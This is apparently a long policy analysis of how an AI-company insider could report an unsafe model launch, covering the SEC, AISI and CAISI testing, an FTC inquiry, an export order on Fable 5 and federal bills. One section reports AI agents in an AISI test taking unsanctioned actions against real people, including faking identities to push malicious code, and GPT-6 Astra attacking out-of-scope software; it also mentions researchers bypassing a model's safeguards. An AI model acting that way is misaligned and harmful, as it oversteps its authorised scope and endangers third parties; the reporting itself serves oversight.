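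Some tips never reach the SEC's enforcement staff, and the staff receive others but do not use them. The SEC gives both as reasons for refusing awards. Its 2025 report does not give the share of tips that lead to investigations or the usual time from a tip to action, so an insider cannot use it to estimate how likely the SEC is to act on her tip.

The number of awards is a poor substitute for those figures. The SEC granted awards to 48 people in 2025, about one for every 560 tips received that year, or one for every 310 if tips from the two prolific filers are excluded. Most of the winners had probably sent their tips years earlier.

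Award payments fell from over $255 million in 2024 to about $60 million in 2025. According to Phillips & Cohen, the 2024 total included a single award of about $98 million, and the number of recipients hardly changed. Advocates in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that people will be less willing to report if the SEC keeps denying awards. The rise in tips doesn't refute this warning, because people who filed in 2025 could not yet have seen that year's totals.

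The clearest official finding on how the SEC handles specialised tips dates from 2009, when its inspector general reported that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud over 16 years and had never investigated them competently. Harry Markopolos, who understood options trading, had sent detailed arguments that Madoff's returns could not be real, but the inspector general found that inexperienced staff had failed to appreciate his analysis. The SEC has since rebuilt its system for handling tips and hired more market specialists, so it may well do better with a complex financial fraud today. Assessing a test of whether an AI model helps people make pathogens is much further from its usual work.

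### What a sorter could do with the evaluator's report

The first person to read the evaluator's report may be a capable securities lawyer who has never trained a machine-learning model. If the report opens with a model's scores on virology questions, he may have no easy way to tell whether they are alarming or ordinary. Her report may also compete for his attention with a tip about someone who is stealing pensioners' savings now.

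Her lawyer could make the sorter's job much easier by starting the report with what the company told investors. The report could quote the company's statement that it applies its safety framework before every release, then include the page of the framework that requires the filter, her test result and the launch plan that omits the filter. The sorter can compare those documents without understanding the test. He can also check whether the company is listed or raising money, who made the statement and when the launch is.

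He still could not check her technical claim without an outside expert, but he could pass the report on without checking it first. He would only need to see that the company might be misleading investors and that the evidence could be out of date in three weeks.

The report's chances would also depend on how the SEC official reviewing it classified it. Phillips & Cohen quote Atkins as saying that the SEC has redirected resources towards fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust. A tip about false claims in a share offering fits those priorities, while one labelled "AI safety" may look like a matter for another agency. If the company is private, is not selling shares and has told investors nothing about its safeguards, the official would have good reason to close the file, however dangerous the model was.

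If he sends it to an investigator, staff still need a formal order of investigation before they can subpoena documents or testimony, and the Commission's approval before they can file a case, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman's Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors*. Before getting that order, they could call the company and ask whether its statement about safeguards was still accurate. With an offering approaching, the company's lawyers would take that call seriously and might insist on finishing the filter.

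The company might also choose the cheaper option of telling investors before the launch that the filter was unfinished, then releasing the model on schedule. It might still owe a penalty for its earlier statement, but an SEC injunction against misleading investors would not require it to build the filter.

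## Institutes that can test models and agencies that can compel companies

An SEC lawyer who cannot judge the evaluator's pathogen results would ideally ask someone who runs such tests for a government. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ such people, but neither can order a company to hand over documents or delay a release. The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents, but their staff know far more about fraud than about frontier models. An insider therefore tends to find technical expertise and legal power in different offices. The EU AI Office has both, but it has only about 36 people to evaluate models.

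### Money, staff and access to unreleased models

Britain's AISI is much larger than the American CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* leaves out the loan and puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

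CAISI has some very good people for its size. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor left after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director.

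Both institutes can test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. With such access to the evaluator's model, CAISI could check for itself how dangerous the model's unfiltered answers about pathogens are. California's Attorney General would have to rely on the evaluator's results or hire an expert and obtain the model.

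A voluntary agreement offers little security if the company or its government changes its mind. In September, press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote that month that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, according to the company. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models again. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

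It is less clear what the institutes may tell an enforcement agency. CAISI's agreements support information-sharing, and evaluators from other parts of the federal government may join its tests, but its announcement of the agreements does not mention passing evidence to the FTC or a state attorney general. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November, they had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some critics fear this arrangement will let politics influence CAISI's findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

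It is also unclear whether either institute has a procedure for reports from company staff. An employee could write to one anyway, but she might lose legal protection. CAISI is federal but has no enforcement role, so a court might not treat it as a "federal authority" under SB 53. AISI belongs to a foreign government, which the Act does not list. The evaluator would probably be safer writing to California's Attorney General and suggesting that his staff consult CAISI.

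### What AISI detected in 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were attempting a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of that exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

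Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Ordinary customers would probably see much lower rates, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within its limits.

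AISI had not expected the agents to go so far. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, so the activity, which began on 25 July, went unnoticed until general network monitoring raised an alarm three days later. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped every run within about an hour.

By September AISI had turned this kind of incident into a test. It put GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off. The model attacked software outside the scope of its task, and completed the attack, 29.2% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked even after AISI had spelled out which systems were in scope. AISI's main caveat was that the model might have behaved differently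 because it noticed signs of a simulation.

AISI concluded that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing new models, and that finding failures nobody has seen before is still an unsolved problem. An insider could help by telling the testers about an incident that her company had kept quiet. They could then check whether the next model did the same thing, which they might not otherwise think to do.

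In AISI's latest results, from 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders and some of its protections were off, so a real company with a good security team might do better. AISI had planned to use this test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

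AISI published its results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale. OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. An institute can therefore test a model before launch, yet everyone outside the company and the government may learn the results only afterward.

### What followed in law

After the July incident, AISI told GitHub, the site where the agents had been active, and contacted others affected. It worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation and planned an independent review by METR. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, it also briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre advises organisations on protecting their computers and does not regulate AI developers. AISI does not list an enforcement agency among the bodies it told.

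The most concrete restriction was one AISI placed on itself. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

The British government has moved more slowly on duties for developers. On 12 October Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any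 reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that had been attacked. If so, a developer that discovered a near miss in its own laboratory would not have to report it.

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government still has no such bill. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence and let the government monitor work towards it. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill will probably make little progress without government support.

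AISI can evidently get the attention of senior people. It shared the December findings with the prime minister before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments as soon as the findings were public. That advice was quick and sensible, but it left the work to the possible victims. If AISI found that the evaluator's model was dangerous without its filter, it could warn ministers and the company within days, but the company could still launch on schedule.

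### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has the legal powers that both institutes lack. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites Axios as reporting that the demands cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The agency also wants marketing materials and plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Even if the inquiry began on the last day of summer, the FTC took about three weeks to send the demands, and the evaluator has only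 that long in total.

An FTC official told ABC News that the agency's AI safety inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

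An FTC deception case would fit the evaluator's situation fairly well. If her company tells customers that it applies its safety framework before every release, launching without the filter would make that statement false. She would not need to know what investors had been told, which she would need for a report to the SEC. The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction before the launch if it has reason to believe that the company is about to break the law.

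Unfairness is a less certain basis. A pathogen might kill people who are not the company's customers, and the company would argue that a very unlikely disaster is not a "likely" injury. If it kept the model for internal use, it could also argue that no consumer had dealt with the model.

The FTC has long brought cases over poor computer security. These have produced billions of dollars in settlements, though FTC investigations can also end without any action, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*. Since 2023, an Office of Technology has helped the agency's lawyers. Its staff should therefore be able to follow an account of AI agents breaking into a website, but the FTC is not known for the expertise needed to judge whether a model's virology score is alarming.

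Politics may also limit the inquiry. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation. He could learn of technical warnings there sooner than most enforcers, or he could be reluctant to sue a company the administration wants to succeed.

### Whether separation keeps companies cooperating

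A good practical argument for keeping testers out of enforcement is that a company that lends officials a model with its safeguards off shows them its weaknesses. If those officials might tell a prosecutor what they found, the company's lawyers would advise it to lend less, which a voluntary agreement would allow.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, which had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, later found two unknown security flaws in it. An attack combining these flaws with another weakness worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says such work has strengthened its safeguards. The company has an interest in praising voluntary arrangements, but few companies would invite such a search if each discovery could lead to a fine.

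The argument is weaker when a company hears the warning and does nothing. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, and its results apparently had little influence. Even when CAISI's experts find something serious, others can therefore make the decision on different grounds.

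Separating testing from enforcement has not guaranteed access to models. AISI has never fined a developer, yet it lost access to at least one important model this year. Enforcement powers don't guarantee access either, as the EU's long wait for access to Mythos shows.

An institute could keep most of the companies' cooperation by referring only the most serious cases. It might promise to keep ordinary flaws confidential while a company repairs them, but to tell an enforcer if the company planned to release a model despite a finding of severe danger. In the evaluator's case, the testers could give her company a week to finish the filter before they wrote to the Attorney General. A company that intended to finish it would lose almost nothing, but one that didn't might refuse to let the institute test its next model. The rule would therefore work much better if the law also required companies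 to give the institute access.

Some people would merge the roles. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that AISI should become the regulator because it already has the expertise. Nuclear regulators combine technical inspection with legal power. But the change would end AISI's voluntary relationship with AI companies, and a regulator in London would still be dealing with companies based mostly in the US.

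### Ways to connect testers and enforcers

Lending staff is probably the quickest improvement. A CAISI biologist on loan to California's Attorney General for two weeks could explain the evaluator's results and suggest which records to demand, without needing to use anything another company had told CAISI in confidence. CAISI already runs a task force of experts from several federal agencies, so officials are used to working across departments, but that group deals with national security and doesn't include the state's lawyers.

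CAISI has few people to lend. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry, and that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million.

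A formal referral procedure would help when an enforcer does not know whom to ask. In the simplest version, an agency could send a technical question to an institute and receive an answer by a fixed date. In the evaluator's case, the agency might ask whether the test results, if genuine, show that the model needs a filter. The institute could answer in days without revealing anything about its own tests. For the institute to send warnings to the enforcer, companies would have to accept new terms or legislators would have to override the old ones.

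Incident reports could become another link between testers and enforcers. If both received the reports, an insider could point out what her company had left out. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that it was considering mandatory reporting by AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. It has since called reporting a national security duty, but it is not known who will check compliance or what the penalties will be, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

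Evaluators placed inside companies could see much more than a government tester who borrows a model. One who sat in the evaluator's meetings would know that the filter was unfinished and could confirm her account the same day. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted the use of independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that companies can limit what these firms see and stop using them. An evaluator who works for an outside firm also has less protection than the company's own staff, because SB 53 does not cover contractors. She could use the EU AI Office's tool, but a company might be able to silence her by letting her firm's contract expire.

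Laws that require auditors try to make such checks harder to avoid. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but according to Transformer they would not have to follow its recommendations. The evaluator's company could learn from an auditor that the filter was missing and still release the model. The bill had not been introduced when Transformer wrote, and most Democrats objected to how far it would displace state law.

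An auditor would be far more useful if it had to tell an official about a danger that the company refused to fix. That duty is also the main thing to look for in state measures on auditors, such as California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois' SB 315. Otherwise, an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason not to disclose a bad finding outside the company. An auditor with that duty could turn one employee's worry into a technical finding that a lawyer can use.

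The FTC may be able to create something similar without a new law. Its settlements over poor data security have often required companies to hire outside assessors for many years and give the agency their findings. If the present inquiry ended in such an order, Anthropic or OpenAI could be legally required to accept outside checks on its testing, and the FTC could seek civil penalties for violations. The order would come too late for a launch three weeks away, but once it took effect, an evaluator could report a breach of its specific terms to the FTC.

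## US federal power over model releases and over state AI laws

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model, acting three days after its launch. It used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. If officials acted as quickly on the evaluator's report, she would have 18 days to spare. But federal action could also hurt her chances, because the White House and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws such as SB 53.

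### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the company received an order to keep both from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was the export restriction on Mythos that the press reported.

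Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which was an "is-informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation under the Act also lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, and an individual who wilfully breaks the Act can go to prison for up to 20 years.

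The letter did not explain what had alarmed the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government does not appear to have published any evidence against it.

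Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also agreed to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on how it releases future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. An Anthropic employee who knew the company had broken one of those promises would therefore have a specific fact to report to the department.

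### Was the order lawful?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The legality of applying them this way depends mainly on whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as "exporting" it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving someone access to Fable counts as an export. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Under the export regulations, giving a foreigner in the US controlled technology or source code can count as an export, but giving them object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, does not. The Commerce Department might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.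 But the regulations exclude object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had also told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A pending bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests Congress does not think BIS already has it. Mayer Brown makes both points but accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives some factual support to the government's worry about foreign military intelligence.

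Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful. A company that received a similar letter might win in court, but it would risk prosecution if it ignored the letter in the meantime. Anthropic disagreed with its letter but obeyed at once. The evaluator needs only a few weeks' delay, so an order of doubtful legality might be enough if her company obeyed it.

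### Whether an insider could prompt a similar order

An insider's report could probably lead to the same kind of order, because neither legal ground depends on who gives Commerce the information. At a July hearing, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said "is informed" letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). When a lawmaker asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and that the people who assess such risks are at CAISI.

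Officials had good reason to listen to Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. They would not know the evaluator. BIS accepts tips about breaches of export rules, but releasing a model without a filter doesn't breach those rules unless Commerce has already imposed a licence requirement. She would have to persuade someone to impose one, and her report might go to an official who usually deals with shipments of computer chips.

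CAISI, which is part of the same department, might assess her technical evidence better, but SB 53 might not protect her if she wrote to it. The department's export officials are more likely to count as a "federal authority" because they enforce the law, and they could ask CAISI to check her results.

Export law may fit the danger she is reporting better than it fit Amazon's. Just Security notes that Commerce can also send these letters about activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that helps people make pathogens could fall under that power if Commerce can show a link to a weapons programme. The legal doubt about remote access would remain, and the power would still cover only foreigners. If her company could verify users' nationality, it could launch on time for Americans, and some of them might also want to make a pathogen. The June order stopped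 all use only because Anthropic had no such check, and other companies now have a strong commercial reason to build one.

The order also restricted internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign staff from the models. It did not stop American employees from using them, so such an order would only partly protect against a model that is dangerous inside the company.

Commerce sent its letter after the launch, but it could in principle require a licence beforehand. The White House has already limited one release in advance simply by asking. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, though OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

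An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. If the evaluator's company is taking part, officials may already have its model. They might be testing it with a filter that the company does not plan to finish in time for release, and they could learn this from her report. Companies are under some pressure to join, since Kessler told lawmakers that those that stay out now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

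The government acted quickly partly because it skipped steps that might have exposed a mistake. It gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and held no interagency review. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". That is a fair request, and such a process would also benefit insiders. When a few officials can act privately and at their discretion, they may treat a company they dislike harshly and ignore a serious report about one they favour.

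The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it sent the letter. In February and March it had declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The administration's record justifying those steps "is slim", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. No public evidence shows that the dispute led to the export order, but a clearer process would make it easier to dismiss the suspicion that it did.

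### Emergency and defence-production powers

Other federal powers look less useful to the evaluator. A supply-chain designation takes away some of a company's customers but does not stop it from releasing a model to everyone else.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, the Act is an even weaker basis than export law for an order like the one in June. The existing emergency order on information technology would not help much, because it was aimed at imports.

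The Defense Production Act allows the president to put government orders ahead of other customers' and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also allows the government to demand information from industry. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs and safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A similar order could help officials check the evaluator's claim. But the Act doesn't obviously allow the president to forbid a product launch. A president might try to allocate so much of a developer's computing capacity to defence work that little was left for customers, but that would require a very broad reading of the law.

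If the company has deceived consumers, an FTC injunction has a firmer legal basis than a letter from Commerce, but the FTC would have to persuade a judge before the launch, while Commerce could send its letter the same day.

### The December 2025 executive order

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that he wanted a single national framework instead of differing state rules, partly to keep pace with China. In the order, he also asked the Commerce Department to find ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

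Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states". He is right that the order does not cancel any state law by itself. The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, which has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

The task force could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers in other states. A free-speech argument may be stronger. SB 53 makes developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on their content policies. The state would answer that a safety plan for a dangerous product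 is different from an opinion about what people should be allowed to post.

SB 53 has survived so far, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may affect how boldly a state enforces its law or whether it passes another.

### Where SB 53 gives way to federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without this provision. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a company to disclose a test, for example, the company might argue that it could not tell California about the test either. The word "strictly" should prevent a company from basing this argument on a vague confidentiality clause.

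The Act also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. Developers could then comply without reporting to California. This would save them from filing the same report twice, but state officials could be left without the company's account to compare with an insider's.

### Bills in Congress and the November elections

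Only Congress could displace SB 53 without first winning a constitutional argument. The most developed proposal is the package that began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up because up to eight House committees would otherwise have had to handle it. The House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

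The draft would preempt state laws on how developers build AI models. This preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would create federal duties that could replace those in state laws. Frontier companies would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Those duties would give an insider a federal legal basis for a report, but they would not let the government stop a launch. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

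Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have their own AI bill and were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but that both parties were internally divided.

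Any of these bills that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected on 3 November meets, will lapse. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee work. California also voted for a new governor on 3 November, because Newsom could not run for a third term. His successor will inherit the recommendation for an emergency shutdown power.

### What state attorneys general would keep

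If SB 53 were no longer in force, California's Attorney General could still use the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, the general laws he is using against OpenAI. The federal draft would leave general consumer-protection laws in place. The table shows how those laws apply to reports like the evaluator's.

| What the insider reports | With SB 53 | Under general state law alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
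| The company told customers it would use a safeguard, then released the model without it | A likely deceptive practice, and a breach of SB 53 if the framework requires the safeguard | A likely deceptive practice |
| Only the company's published framework promised the safeguard | A breach of the framework | Possibly deceptive, if the company still publishes a framework |
| The company hid a critical safety incident | A failure to report | A violation only if it misled people |
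| The model is dangerous and the company promised nothing | No clear violation | No clear violation, though public nuisance might apply |

The Attorney General would lose the most in the middle two rows. Without SB 53, a company could withdraw its framework or fill it with vague language, leaving him fewer promises to enforce. He also could no longer use the Unfair Competition Law, which penalizes businesses for breaking other laws, to enforce SB 53.

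The public nuisance claim might also be at risk. The draft protects general consumer, privacy and civil rights statutes, and public nuisance does not clearly belong to any of those categories. California is using the claim to challenge how OpenAI tests models before release, and the draft would stop states from regulating developers' conduct at that stage. OpenAI would probably argue that the claim regulates the same conduct through an older legal doctrine.

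If SB 53's employee protections lost effect along with the rest of the Act, the evaluator would no longer have a protected way to tell the state about a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law would still protect employees who reported a violation of law, including a new federal law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill could fill that gap for her. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the House has its own version. It would protect contractors, which SB 53 does not. It would also cover more than lawbreaking. According to Legal 500, an "AI violation" includes a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, which is close to what the evaluator wants to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recalls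 that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for help in 2024 because ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were not yet illegal.

Under S. 1792, an AI insider whose employer punished her would complain to the Secretary of Labor through a procedure borrowed from aviation law. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, according to Congress Docket. She could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026).

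The 180 days are more than eight times as long as the time left before the launch, and labour officials would decide only whether the company had retaliated against the evaluator. The bill protects people who report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress, but it doesn't require any of those bodies to investigate. Aviation workers can take a safety concern to a regulator with power over aircraft. The bill borrows their complaint procedure but creates no similar regulator for AI.

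AIWI wants Congress to forbid contracts that discourage reporting, as the SEC's rule does, and to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. It also wants courts to be able to order relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation has occurred. These changes would probably bring in more reports, and sooner, but they would not give any official a new duty to act on those reports.

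A separate bill, Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would have a federal department decide which developers and models pose significant risks, and work with other agencies to "receive, analyze, and act upon" incident reports. Together, the two bills could create a place to send information and protect an employee who points out omissions in her company's report. The department would still need the power to stop a release.

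Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that avoids a long debate but that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. It is with the Senate's health and labour committee, so Grassley cannot move it forward from the Judiciary Committee, which he chairs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the health and labour committee's chairman in support. Like the others, the bill will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it.

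### One national rule or many state ones

The case for a national rule is strong in principle. A company releases much the same model in every state, and complying with 50 sets of disclosure rules would take time that its engineers could spend on safety. The country also has few people who can judge a pathogen test, and it makes more sense for one federal agency to hire a team of them than for every state attorney general to compete for them. That agency could also share intelligence with the military, deal with foreign governments and give insiders a single place to send reports.

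States can answer that they have acted while Congress has not. California passed a law that protects some AI insiders, and it sued OpenAI within four months of the Hugging Face disclosure. Having several enforcers also helps when one has a reason to hold back. California depends on tax revenue from AI companies, and federal officials may not want to slow an industry they are promoting. If one ignored the evaluator's report, she could take it to the other.

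A federal law would be better for an insider if it protected contractors as well as employees, gave one agency the experts and the power to delay a launch, and set a deadline for answering urgent reports. The package in Congress falls well short, so replacing state laws with it now would remove some protection before anything equivalent existed. Congress could also set one national standard and let the states help enforce it, as the federal law on children's online privacy does. Under that law, the FTC writes the rules, and a state attorney general can sue a company that breaks them.

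## Nuclear safety allegations and the Millstone shutdown

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much of what the evaluator would want from a federal AI agency. It employs engineers who understand the technology, it can order a reactor to shut down, and its staff follow written deadlines when a nuclear worker reports a danger. Yet in the 1990s, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut spent years raising a safety problem before the reactors shut down.

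### From a phone call to the review board

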